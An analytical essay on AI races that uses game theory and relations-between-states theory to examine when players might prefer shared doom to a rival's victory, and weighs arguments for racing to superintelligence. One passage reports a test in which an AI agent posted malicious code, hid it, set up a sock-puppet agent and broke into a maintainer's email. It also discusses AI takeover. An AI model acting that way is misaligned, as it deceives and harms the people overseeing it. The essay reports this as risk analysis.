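# Preferring shared doom to defeat: mutually assured destruction and the all-lose outcome in AI races

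## How an AI race can end: one winner, a pause, or everyone losing

An AI race is a competition between companies or states to be first to build very powerful AI, in which caution slows a competitor down. Its furthest endpoint is superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain. The race could end with one side in front, or with a mutual pause in which no side builds the dangerous system. It could also end in doom, the all-lose outcome, in which a catastrophe such as loss of control over the AI ruins the winner along with everyone else. Some players may rank a rival's victory as low as doom, or lower.

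Coming first could matter more in an AI race than in most industries, because AI can do AI research. A company that builds a system as good as its own engineers can run many copies of it to design the next system, which then designs the one after that. If each round goes faster than the one before (an "intelligence explosion"), a lead of a few months might grow into a gap that no rival can close. The leader could then stay ahead permanently by breaking into its rivals' computers, designing better weapons or outproducing everyone.

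None of this is certain, because a shortage of chips may slow the rounds down, and secrets leak. Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped invent the method of training AI on human ratings, told Patel (2026), in the interview *Paul Christiano*, that if a lab built very powerful AI and held it back for safety, there would be a good chance of the system or the techniques behind it leaking or being stolen. If a rival got hold of them, the lead would not last. But racers will compete for a decisive lead as long as they believe one is possible, and that belief is common. According to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), the United States and China are both seeking a decisive advantage, and President Trump has said repeatedly that the nation that leads on AI "wins".

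A developer that tests a model for months before release, or shelves it after a bad test, gives any rival that does neither time to catch up or pull ahead. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) argue that competition would pressure even companies that want to take more care to keep pace. They point to examples from older industries, such as the Ford Pinto. Under pressure from imports, Ford designed and built the car in only 25 months and sold it with a fuel tank that could explode in a rear collision.

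Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports Christiano's estimate that fixing the security would take at least months, and possibly six to twelve. A company six months ahead of its nearest rival could lose its whole lead during such a pause.

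For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks from AI. Competition between developers or states tied for the highest average severity. The experts' average estimate was a 16.6% chance that it would cause catastrophic harm within five years if companies and governments carried on as before. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. A winner could survive many disasters of that size, and might even come out stronger.

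### Why the winner can be a victim

Doom differs from the other outcomes because a country that "wins" the race is no better off than one that loses it. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes a November 2026 lecture in Toronto in which Christiano defined an AI takeover as a situation where AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots". In his view, anyone who wanted to stop them, including Donald Trump, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die during the change or shortly after it, and that even if they did not, human self-determination would be more or less over.

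The builder of an AI may fail to control it, partly because of how developers train these systems. They reward a model for scoring well, for instance on people's ratings of its answers, and a model can raise its score by helping people or by deceiving whoever scores it. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, recounts an example from Christiano's lecture. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent built on Anthropic's model Claude tried to complete a task by posting malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent hid what it had done, set up a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the code, and broke into the maintainer's email.

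That incident was small and people caught it, but they might not catch one involving a superintelligence. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer for whom the lecture series is named, compared supervising a superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising an extremely tough adult. The problem is the same whichever company or country owns the model.

### Four outcomes and two separate questions

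Seen from the side of one player, the race has four possible endings:

- The player builds the AI first and keeps it under control. The value of this to the player is W, for winning.
- A rival builds it first and keeps it under control. The value is L, for losing.
- Nobody builds it. This is the mutual pause, and it serves as the zero point of the scale.
- Somebody builds it and the AI ruins everyone. The value is D, for doom.

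For most players, W is positive, and L and D are negative. The symbol p stands for the chance that the AI that gets built causes doom.

Estimates of p vary widely. Christiano told Patel that the risk of a takeover in the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and that superintelligence had perhaps a one-in-three chance of arriving within the year if nobody slowed down. Neither number is p, because p is conditional on somebody building the system. Dividing the first by the second gives a p of about 0.3, but this is crude, because only the second is conditional on no slowdown and a takeover might come some time after the system that carries it out. Saeri and colleagues cite an earlier tournament in which forecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. Extinction is a narrower event than takeover, so the figures don't directly conflict, but they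 still leave p very uncertain.

Whether D lies above or below L does not depend on p. Suppose a player must choose between two certain outcomes: a rival builds superintelligence safely, or the AI ruins everybody. A player who picks the rival's victory has D below L, one who picks doom has D above L, and one who is indifferent has D equal to L. (Formal models of the race measure the strength of such feelings as "enmity".) Someone who believes p is 0.5 could still rank doom far below defeat, and someone who believes p is 0.01 could still prefer doom. Better safety tests might change what either of them believes about p, but would not change either ranking.

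Hendrycks and colleagues write that "we are all on the same side when it comes to existential risks", meaning risks of extinction or of a disaster from which humanity could never recover. This is true of players who rank doom last, but less obviously true of a player for whom doom is exactly as bad as losing (D equals L). If such a player has dropped out of the race, it gets the same value from the rival's success as from the rival's catastrophe, so the rival's safety work is worth nothing to it.

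Leaders can accept a risk of extinction to avoid defeat without preferring extinction to defeat. In an example from the same paper, military leaders might believe that developing an AI weapon brings a 10% chance of human extinction, while doing without it brings a 99% chance of losing a war. According to the paper, rational leaders may accept the 10% risk. If the weapon removes the danger of defeat, forgoing it carries no risk of extinction, and an outcome with neither counts as zero, then the expected harm is 10% of the harm of extinction with the weapon and 99% of the harm of defeat without it. Building the weapon is therefore the better choice whenever extinction is less than 9.9 times as bad as defeat, so even a leader who thought extinction nine times as bad could still choose to build it.

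### The race as a game

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose. A *payoff* is the value that a player places on a result. When the result is uncertain, the usual payoff is the *expected value*, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

Suppose that two players, A and B, can each race or pause, and that both have W = 10, L = −10, D = −50 and p = 0.1. If both race, each has an even chance of coming first. Assume that p is the same whether one player races or two, although this may understate p when both race, since two racers in a hurry may well cut more corners than one. The payoffs are then as follows.

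- Racing alone: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4
- Pausing alone: 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−50) = −14
- Both racing: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−50) = −5, where the 0 is the average of winning and losing
- Both pausing: 0

In the table, A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0, 0 | −14, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, −14 | −5, −5 |

Racing is a *dominant strategy* here, meaning that it gives a player a better result whatever the other player does. If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 0 by pausing. If B races, A gets −5 by racing and −14 by pausing. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. The only one in this table is for both to race. Both would be better off pausing, at 0 each instead of −5, but a mutual pause is not an equilibrium because either player could get 4 by switching to racing. A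 and B therefore end up with a 10% chance of doom, even though each thinks doom is five times as bad as defeat.

Changing the numbers in the table can produce a different game. Four named games often come up in arguments about AI, and they differ in how the players rank the table's four cells. The equilibria listed here exclude strategies that involve choosing at random.

| Game | Ranking, from best to worst | Equilibrium | Example |
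|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | race alone, both pause, both race, pause alone | both race | Two suspects each inform on the other, though both would do better to keep silent. |
| Stag hunt (or trust dilemma) | both pause, race alone, both race, pause alone | both pause, or both race | Two hunters can bring down a stag together, but either may run off after a hare. |
| Chicken | race alone, both pause, pause alone, both race | one races, the other pauses | Two drivers speed toward each other, and whoever swerves loses face. |
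| Deadlock | race alone, both race, both pause, pause alone | both race | Two states would each rather both have a new weapon than both give it up. |

When p is 0.1, A and B are in a prisoner's dilemma. If p doubles to 0.2, racing alone is worth −2, which is less than the 0 from a mutual pause, and the game becomes a stag hunt even though the players' values haven't changed. So we can't tell which game the real AI race is without some estimate of the numbers.

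The effect of how players rank defeat and doom is easiest to see in the game of chicken. The game depends on each driver preferring humiliation to a crash, which is why strategists have long compared nuclear standoffs to it. If both drivers would rather crash than swerve, their two worst outcomes switch places and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither has any reason to swerve.

### The race in late 2026

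These outcomes are a practical concern because superintelligence may be near and the racers distrust each other. Christiano opened his Toronto lectures on 9 November 2026 by saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Wells reports that he called the risk "something like a coin flip" if development goes as fast as possible, and exceptionally high even if governments slow it sharply. In September, ABC News reported American accusations that China was extracting capabilities from US models, and Chinese accusations that the US wanted a monopoly on AI. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* warned that the two countries risked driving humanity "off a cliff". Relations have since improved somewhat. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported an agreement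 to start talks. The talks will cover testing methods and a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In November, Trump and Xi Jinping also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). These are real steps, but a country can take all of them without slowing AI development. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) already expected new American curbs on AI chips to strain the détente.

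### Three claims that sound alike

The claim that a government "would rather risk the end of the world than lose to its rival" could mean three things.

*The government prefers doom to defeat.* It would choose certain doom over certain defeat, so D is above L. Warning such a government that resistance will end in doom does not deter it, because it already prefers that outcome to losing.

*The government accepts a risk of doom to avoid defeat.* It considers doom worse than defeat, perhaps far worse, but races because it thinks doom is unlikely enough, or defeat likely enough, to justify the risk. The leaders weighing a 10% chance of extinction against a 99% chance of losing a war may be reasoning this way, and evidence that the risk of extinction is 60% should change their minds.

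*The government reaches doom though nobody ranks doom above defeat.* Every player would prefer a mutual pause to racing, but none can bring one about alone. A and B are in this position at −5 each, and they have no way to bind each other to the pause.

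## Relative, absolute and spiteful preferences

A government that prefers shared doom to defeat (D above L) may still like winning or a mutual pause far better than either of them. Governments can share this ranking for different reasons, and the reason affects what could change their minds. A government with an *absolute preference* considers only what happens to its own side, not what the victor gains. It prefers doom if it expects life under the victor to be worse than death, for instance because the victor would enslave the population.

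Someone with a *relative preference* judges an outcome by the rival's result as well as their own. Suppose a race leaves one country ten times richer and its rival a hundred times richer. The first country's leader might call that a disaster if they have a strong relative preference. *Spite* is a willingness to accept a loss in order to make a rival worse off, without expecting any further gain. People often hurt a rival as a means to something else, such as safety or market share, and that is not spite.

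### Enmity as a limit on risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI and represents their fear of losing with a single number, *enmity* (e). A team values its own success at 1, an AI disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who builds the AI, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks another team's success is as bad as a disaster.

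A team's enmity, e, is also the largest chance of disaster it will accept to win when the alternative is a rival's safe victory. Suppose the team can either let a rival win safely or cut corners and come first for certain, with a chance x that its own AI causes a disaster. Winning without a disaster is worth 1 and a disaster is worth 0, so cutting corners is worth 1 − x. Letting the rival win is worth 1 − e, so the team does better by cutting corners whenever x is less than e.

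If e is 0.4, the team will accept a disaster risk of up to 40%. If e is above 1, the rival's success is worth less than 0, and the team would prefer certain disaster to it. Armstrong and colleagues mention teams that "hate each other so much" that they would prefer a disaster, but leave them outside the paper's scope.

For a player with values W, L and D, enmity is (W − L) / (W − D). Players A and B have W = 10, L = −10 and D = −50, so each has an enmity of 20/60, or one third. Each would accept up to a one-in-three risk of doom to win rather than lose.

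The word "enmity" is a little misleading, because the number can be high without any hostility. Suppose A comes to believe that superintelligence would cure every disease, and raises W from 10 to 100. A's enmity rises to 110/150, or about 0.73, although A dislikes B no more than before and hasn't changed its values for defeat (L) or doom (D). A big enough prize can bring enmity as close to 1 as you like, but enmity exceeds 1 only if L is below D, which doesn't depend on W. So a team that would take enormous risks to win may still rank doom last.

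The three values also leave out a mutual pause, because somebody always builds the AI in this model. On the same scale, A and B would value a mutual pause at 50/60, or five sixths. Each would therefore accept up to a one-in-six chance of doom to win rather than pause together, and up to a one-in-three chance to win rather than lose.

### How strong a relative preference has to be

A relative preference might be enough to make doom look better than defeat, even without any fear of mistreatment. In an example invented for this report, a player's utility is its own result minus k times its rival's result. Victory gives the winner 1 and the loser 0, so the loser is no worse off than before the race. Doom gives each side −d.

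- Defeat is worth 0 − k × 1 = −k.
- Doom is worth −d − k × (−d) = −d(1 − k).

The player prefers doom to defeat when d(1 − k) is less than k, or equivalently when d is less than k/(1 − k). The table shows this limit for several values of k. The last column gives the player's enmity if doom is nine times as bad as victory is good.

| k, the weight on the rival's result | Doom beats defeat if d is below | Enmity when d = 9 |
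|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, so never | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 1.00 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 1.83 |
| 1 | no limit | 2.00 |

A player who gives the rival's result half the weight of its own prefers doom to defeat only if doom is less bad than victory is good, and hardly anyone thinks of extinction that way. As this weight, k, rises further, the limit on how bad doom can be climbs steeply, because the rival's suffering cancels most of the player's own. When k is 0.9, satisfaction at the rival's ruin offsets 90% of the player's loss. When k is 1, it offsets the whole loss, so the player prefers doom to defeat however bad doom is.

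But a player with a k of 1 is odd in another way. It values both a mutual pause and doom at 0, so it would be indifferent between a peaceful agreement and human extinction. A player with a k of 0.99 is nearly as strange, since with d at 9 it values doom at −0.09, only slightly below the pause. It is hard to believe that a government prefers doom to defeat for purely relative reasons, because it would need to have preferences like these.

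Direct harm from defeat can add to relative feeling as a reason to prefer doom. If defeat harms the loser by an amount c, the loser prefers doom when d is less than (c + k)/(1 − k). For A and B, c is 1 and d is 5, with the value of victory as the unit, so either would prefer doom to defeat if its k were above two thirds. If defeat did no direct harm, k would have to be above five sixths.

### Do states care about relative gains, or fear them?

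Scholars of international relations argued for years about whether states think in relative terms. According to The Open University's *Relative gains*, a state that pursues absolute gains wants to be better off than before, while one that pursues relative gains wants to gain more than the other party. If the United States and China cared only about relative gains, they might give up economic growth that both could have had.

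Liberal institutionalists think that states can often cooperate for mutual benefit and that international institutions help them do it. Their realist opponents stress that no authority stands above states to enforce their promises, a condition both camps call anarchy. The realist Grieco (1988) argued in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* that anarchy makes states "defensive positionalists", whose fundamental goal is "to prevent others from achieving advances in their relative capabilities". Such states will turn down a deal that brings them large gains if their partners would gain more.

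Grieco also offered a formula, in which a state's utility is its own payoff minus K times the gap between the other state's payoff and its own. (Grieco used a lowercase k, capitalized here to distinguish it from the k above.) In defeat the gap is 1, so defeat is worth −K. In doom both sides lose the same amount, so the gap is zero and doom is worth −d. A state therefore prefers doom whenever d is less than K. This is the earlier preference on a different scale, with K equal to k/(1 − k), so a K of 9 corresponds to a k of 0.9. As long as K is finite, a bad enough catastrophe is always worse than defeat.

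Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, showed that the formula doesn't match Grieco's verbal rule. If a deal gives a state 25 units of some good and its partner 60, the state should refuse under the rule, because the partner gains 35 more. But with K at 0.7, the formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, which is above zero, so the state should accept.

Lieshout's other objection, which is more important for AI, is that Grieco neglected what a state would get without a deal. A state might hate to see an ally gain far more than it does, but still join the alliance if the alternative is certain destruction by a common enemy. Similarly, an AI agreement that leaves a country somewhat behind might look worse to it than an equal agreement but still better than a race that ends in doom. This argument only works on a country that considers doom worse than falling behind.

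In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, Powell (1991) traced states' concern for relative gains to the constraints they face, whereas earlier work had generally attributed it to their preferences. The states in Powell's model want only to do well for themselves. If the losses from fighting are low enough to make force worth using, they act as if they cared about relative gains, because a partner that gains more can turn its advantage into military strength. If the losses are too high, the same states cooperate. The blog post *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) draws an analogy to economics, where economists expect a firm to behave differently under monopoly than under competition but assume that it wants to maximize profit in both.

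Suppose that in Lieshout's deal, the state getting 25 doesn't care about its partner's payoff but expects the partner to use its new strength to seize 30 units later. The deal is then worth −5, and the state refuses. An outside observer might conclude that the state was sensitive to gaps, with a K of about 0.86. But if a treaty or a strong defense made the seizure impossible, this state would accept the deal, while a state that really had a K of 0.86 would still refuse.

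Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that relative gains can block a mutually beneficial deal only if two conditions hold: the states can't commit not to use a relative gain to extort more in future, and they can't divide the benefits in a way that preserves their current bargaining power. States often enforce agreements by answering each violation with one of their own. Fearon pointed out that this can fail when a deal shifts future power, because the weaker side may no longer be able to retaliate effectively. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* says more bluntly that "there isn't a second time" if one side can eliminate the other.

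An AI race could fully meet Fearon's first condition. If a superintelligence gave its owner a permanent lead, the loser might never be able to punish a broken promise. A country could then intensely fear its rival's victory without caring how its own wealth or status compared with the rival's. It's less clear that the second condition holds. Countries could in principle share access to the technology. If no country gained relative to the others, relative gains couldn't block a deal.

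Fear of force is a kind of absolute preference. A state with this fear dislikes its rival's victory because of what the rival might do next, so it ranks doom above defeat only if it expects defeat to bring something worse than death. A credible promise of decent treatment could reverse that ranking, but it would do little to sway a state that can't bear to come second, because the rival would still have won.

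### Rivals, numbers and the pause

Relative preferences may lose some of their force when there are more players. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that the pursuit of relative gains impedes cooperation between two states but matters much less when there are more than two. The same happens in the doom example if a player compares itself with the average of its rivals. With three rivals, one rival's victory raises that average only a third as much as a single rival's would, so a player whose k is 0.9 prefers doom only when d is below 3, rather than below 9. This effect depends on the averaging, so if American leaders compared the United States only with China, a third or fourth competitor would not change the limit on d.

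Snidal also found that relative gains matter much less if the states weren't in a prisoner's dilemma to begin with. The race between A and B is a reason for some caution in applying this to AI. When p is 0.2, the two are in a stag hunt: racing alone gives the racer −2 and the pauser −18, and a mutual pause gives both 0. If each subtracts k times the other's payoff from its own, racing alone becomes worth −2 + 18k. This is more than 0 once k passes one ninth, and the game turns back into a prisoner's dilemma. With k at 0.2, A would value defeat at −12 and doom at −40, so a fairly mild relative preference can undermine a pause even while A still considers doom much worse than defeat.

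The debate ended in disagreement. In the exchange *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993), Grieco accused Snidal of choosing assumptions that avoided the realist argument, and Snidal answered with another proof that the effect of relative gains shrinks as the number of states grows. Grieco found Powell's model constructive but thought it left out other important reasons for states to worry about relative gains.

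The two camps may disagree partly because they are looking for one answer that fits every state. Rousseau tested both camps' assumptions on individuals in *Motivations for choice*, and found that the importance of relative gains varied with the person's beliefs, the opponent and the situation. People also often had other aims, such as an equal split. So a government's k is unlikely to be fixed. The same leaders could have a k near zero toward an ally and a high one toward an enemy, and a change of leader could alter both.

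### Spite and envy

Suppose a bidder at an auction thinks a painting is worth $1,000 but keeps bidding up to $1,500 because a rival badly wants it. If the rival wins at $1,600, the bidder has made the rival pay about $600 more than necessary. If the rival drops out, the bidder has overpaid by $500. The bidding is spiteful if the bidder wants only the rival's loss. The same bids would be an investment, which a purely selfish person might make, if the bidder were a dealer trying to drain the rival's budget before the next painting comes up.

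*How Much Does Users' Psychology Matter in Engineering Mean-Field-Type Games* (Rossi, Tcheukam and Tembine, 2017) describes a similar case among people who both use and sell electricity. A seller that expects to lose an auction stays in it to make the winner sell at a price close to zero. The seller's payoff is its own weighted profit minus its rivals' weighted profits. A seller that puts no weight on its rivals' profits is selfish in the ordinary way, while one that puts no weight on its own profit is purely malicious and will give up any amount of it to harm them.

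Between those extremes, dividing by the weight on the seller's own profit gives the formula from the doom example, which is the player's own result minus k times the rival's. A player whose k is 0.9 will pay up to 90 cents to cost its rival a dollar. So a relative preference of this form amounts to spite, unless k only reflects a fear of what the rival might do later.

Hirota (2025) distinguishes envy from spite in *Rational Adversaries and the Maintenance of Fragility*. Models of spite put a negative weight on the other player's payoff regardless of who is ahead. Models of envy lower a player's utility only when the other player is ahead, and many also lower it for guilt when the player itself is ahead. An envious player therefore stops wanting to hurt a rival once the two are level, but a spiteful player still wants to.

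Envy and spite can both lead a player to prefer doom to defeat, since doom leaves nobody ahead. A worse catastrophe gives an envious player no extra comfort and only makes it suffer more. But a spiteful player whose k is above 1 gains more from each additional unit of the rival's loss than it suffers from each unit of its own. If k is 1.1 and the shared loss d is above 10, this player would even choose doom over winning.

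The word "racer" hardly fits at that point. Hirota's model contains a related adversary, who stands outside the game and values the gap between what others could achieve together and what they do achieve. This adversary would welcome doom whichever player was ahead, so it isn't choosing doom to avoid defeat.

### A hostage and a doomed leader

A hostage who would rather die than surrender has an absolute preference if they expect torture or regard betraying comrades as worse than death, even though the case may seem a clear example of preferring doom to defeat. One way to check is to imagine that the captors would gain nothing from the surrender. If the hostage would then give in, they were objecting to the captors' success.

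But the hostage's death differs from shared doom, because people who choose death over surrender usually leave behind something they care about, such as a family, a country or a faith, and may be dying to protect it. An AI catastrophe could destroy those too. A soldier who would die to keep an invader out of a city hasn't shown that he would accept the death of everyone in it, and many residents might prefer to live under occupation. Saying "I would rather die than lose" is therefore weak evidence that someone would choose doom for everybody.

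Leaders raise the opposite problem, because a leader may lose more from defeat than the country does. Suppose a country has the same values as A (W = 10, L = −10 and D = −50), which give it an enmity of one third. Its ruler expects to be executed if the country is defeated. If the ruler cares only about personal survival, defeat and doom are both worth −50, and the ruler's enmity is 60/60, or 1. Such a ruler would take any gamble that offered some chance of winning rather than accept defeat, because shared ruin would be no worse.

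The ruler is indifferent between defeat and doom, which is neither spite nor strictly a preference for doom. Even a little concern for the country makes doom the worse outcome. If the ruler gives the country's result a weight of 10% and personal survival 90%, defeat is worth −46 and doom −50. The ruler's enmity is still 56/60, so the ruler would accept up to a 93% risk of doom to win, whereas citizens would accept at most 33%.

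Outsiders could easily mistake this ruler for a fanatic, but a credible offer of safe exile would reveal the difference. If exile made defeat no worse for the ruler than for the country, the ruler's enmity would fall to one third, whereas a ruler driven by hatred of the enemy would have no reason to become more cautious. If exile were so comfortable that defeat was worth 0 to the first ruler, that ruler's enmity would fall to one sixth, and the ruler might surrender when most citizens would want to keep competing.

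The head of an AI company that lost the race could lose money and standing, but probably not their life, so they have little reason to see defeat and doom as equally bad. Their interests are more likely to differ from the public's because of the size of the prize, since the winner could become extraordinarily rich and powerful. As in the example where W rose from 10 to 100, that alone could make someone willing to run a very high risk of doom while still ranking doom last.

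## The argument that a rival's victory would be as bad as extinction

People who put a rival's victory on a level with doom usually have an absolute reason. They expect the winner of the race to rule everyone else forever, and they think that would be about as bad as dying. Their case for racing has five premises:

1. The first to build superintelligence gains decisive and lasting power.
2. The rival would use that power to dominate everyone else.
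3. Permanent domination is as bad as extinction, or nearly.
4. Racing makes the rival's victory less likely.
5. The racer would control what it builds.

The conclusion is that a country should race to superintelligence even if this adds to the risk of doom.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this case in June 2024, in a chapter of Situational Awareness called "The Free World Must Prevail". Vice President JD Vance raised the same worry in May 2025, when the columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the US government could pause AI if it became dangerous. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well, and Americans might then be "enslaved" to Chinese AI.

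Someone can accept much of the argument and still want to go more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly, but also wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". Bauschard (2026) quotes that passage in *The Race to What?* and complains that Amodei asserts the danger more than he demonstrates it.

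The claim that defeat is as bad as extinction matters only if racing might kill everyone. If a country were certain it could control its AI, racing would add nothing to the risk of extinction, so even a mild preference for winning would be reason enough to race.

### Premise 1: the winner gains lasting power

Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War of 1991 as his model for a decisive advantage. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but an American-led coalition defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. Situational Awareness puts the coalition's losses at 292 people and 31 tanks, and Iraq's at 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this result to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He argues that if billions of automated scientists could do a century of military research in under a decade, a lead of one to three years in superintelligence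 might be just as decisive. He thinks the side with that lead could even find and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them.

Winning a war doesn't make power permanent, but Aschenbrenner also argues that AI could. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and police, who can refuse orders or stage a coup. An army of obedient robots would remove that risk, and AI could search the whole population for signs of dissent.

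In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that being first to AGI, which they define as AI that at least matches the most competent humans at every cognitive task, would be enough to dominate rivals. If AI progress is pictured as a series of numbered levels, a country at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15, but perhaps not one at level 29. The leader would therefore have to open a wide gap and hold it while rivals stole its models, trained their own systems on its outputs or sabotaged its data centers. AI companies generally rate a 2 or a 3 on a five-level scale of computer security, and only security level 5 would keep out a well-resourced state that made the theft a top priority.

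Other critics doubt that better AI would turn into military power so easily. Bauschard notes that one country could have the best model while another had the best robots or the most factories, and that somebody still has to mine the minerals and build the drones. James Fearon, the political scientist who studied when relative gains block a deal, has also written about AI and nuclear weapons. He thinks that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026).

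Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that an intelligence explosion could take the leader from level 15 to level 30 before anyone could copy it. But they argue that a decisive advantage requires somebody to stay in control of the AI, and that a faster explosion makes this less likely.

The idea that the winner's power would last is also in tension with Aschenbrenner's claim that China can catch up because breaking into American labs is "trivial". If that remained true, an American lead wouldn't last, and there is no obvious reason why a Chinese lead would be much safer from American spies. He wants American labs to secure their secrets, which would protect an American lead, but a lasting Chinese victory would require China to do the same. Coming first could therefore bring decisive and lasting power, but the winner would also have to keep its secrets.

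### Premise 2: the rival would use it to dominate

Aschenbrenner says that he doesn't know what the Chinese Communist Party intends, and that it might behave responsibly. He relies instead on its record, including the internment of a million Uyghurs, the crushing of Hong Kong, mass surveillance and threats against Taiwan. In the passage that Bauschard quotes, Amodei fears that Chinese projects could use AI-driven drones to "militarily dominate democracies".

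A better defense of the premise would apply whatever the winning party's character. Any government with a decisive advantage would know that a rival might one day catch up, and might be reckless enough to build something uncontrollable. Disarming everyone else would be the safest course, and even a fairly decent government might take it.

But this defense applies to the United States too. Aschenbrenner wanted America to use its lead to enforce safety norms on the rest of the world. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, Amodei has advocated using AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". A Chinese official who read either of them could reasonably accept all five premises with the countries' names swapped.

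It is harder to find Chinese officials making this argument. In February 2025, around the time of an AI summit in Paris, they attacked Western limits on access to AI, and Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing said that Beijing wanted to help set global rules, according to Fortune (2025). These complaints, like the more recent accusation that Washington wants a monopoly, are about being shut out, and they are much milder than Vance's talk of enslavement. Beijing may not see an American victory as a catastrophe, or it may not say so in public.

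Americans can reply that their country has elections, courts and a free press. In May 2026 Anthropic argued that democracies, "not authoritarian regimes, must lead" in AI. Amodei also wants democracies to rule out using AI for mass surveillance or propaganda against their own citizens. These are reasons to prefer an American victory, but they may be weaker once America has won. Courts and elections restrain a government partly because it needs soldiers, officials and taxpayers to cooperate, and obedient machines would reduce that need in any country. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators at home.

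A player's enmity rises and falls with the value it places on winning. If player A came to think that its own leaders would probably abuse their victory, it might lower W from 10 to 0, and its enmity would fall from one third to one fifth.

### Premise 3: permanent domination is as bad as extinction

In the Cold War this question had two slogans, "better dead than red" and "better red than dead". The American philosopher Sidney Hook, a former Marxist, and the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who was campaigning for nuclear disarmament, debated it in the magazine *The New Leader* in 1958. BRACERS (2004), the catalogue of Russell's archives, lists Hook's opening article, "Foreign Policy for Survival", from 7 April. Russell replied in May. BRACERS also lists a second exchange in July, with Russell's "Freedom to Survive" and Hook's answer, "Bertrand Russell Retreats".

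*Time* reported, and *Christianity Today* repeated with disgust, that Russell thought nuclear disarmament would probably lead to communist domination but preferred even this to the prospect of nuclear war. His main reason was that people can recover from tyranny but not from extinction. The position hurt his reputation. In 1962 *The Harvard Crimson* said the public saw him as "better red than dead" Bertie, though it defended him as a writer worth reading.

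Hook (1962) did not think people should accept survival on whatever terms were offered. He wrote in a symposium on the Cold War that human freedom was at stake, including "the freedom to say 'no' to tyranny". He also attacked Russell's hope of recovery. The resistance to Hitler could rely on countries that were still free or still fighting, but after a worldwide communist victory no such countries would remain. Hook argued that a communist dictatorship would also set up a fake underground to destroy the real one, and that if it alone had nuclear weapons, it could order a town to hand over its resistance fighters or be annihilated. He expected that the people who had urged disarmament because nobody could survive a war would then urge surrender for the same reason.

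The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, but it never ruled the world or had a nuclear monopoly, so its collapse doesn't show that Russell was right and Hook wrong about a regime that did. Aschenbrenner's robot police would make recovery even harder than Hook imagined. But a dictator who ruled through AI would have to keep control of it through every upgrade and succession, and a single failure could end the regime, though it might also kill everyone.

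How bad a tyranny is depends greatly on how long it lasts. If a regime had a 1% chance of falling each year, it would last 100 years on average and have less than a 1% chance of lasting 500. If humanity would otherwise last another 100,000 years, a century of tyranny would take up 0.1% of that time, while extinction would eliminate all of it. So Russell was right about any tyranny that humanity can expect to outlive, unless life under it is so terrible that even a short period outweighs everything afterwards.

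But permanence isn't enough to make domination as bad as extinction. Let v be the value of a year under the regime, on a scale where a year of free life is worth 1 and a year with nobody alive is worth 0. Permanent domination then loses a fraction 1 − v of the future's value, so it is exactly as bad as extinction only when v is 0. Let c be the chance that a rival's victory leads to permanent domination. If any milder defeat loses almost nothing by comparison, and one's own victory secures a free future, then enmity is c × (1 − v).

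| Value of a year under the regime (v) | c = 25% | c = 50% | c = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, nearly as good as freedom | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 0.5, half as good | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0, no better than nobody existing | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| −0.5, worse than nobody existing | 0.375 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

In this table, enmity reaches 1 only if permanent domination is certain and life under it is worthless or worse. Someone who thinks the first two premises are each 50% likely and sets v at 0.2 has an enmity of 0.2.

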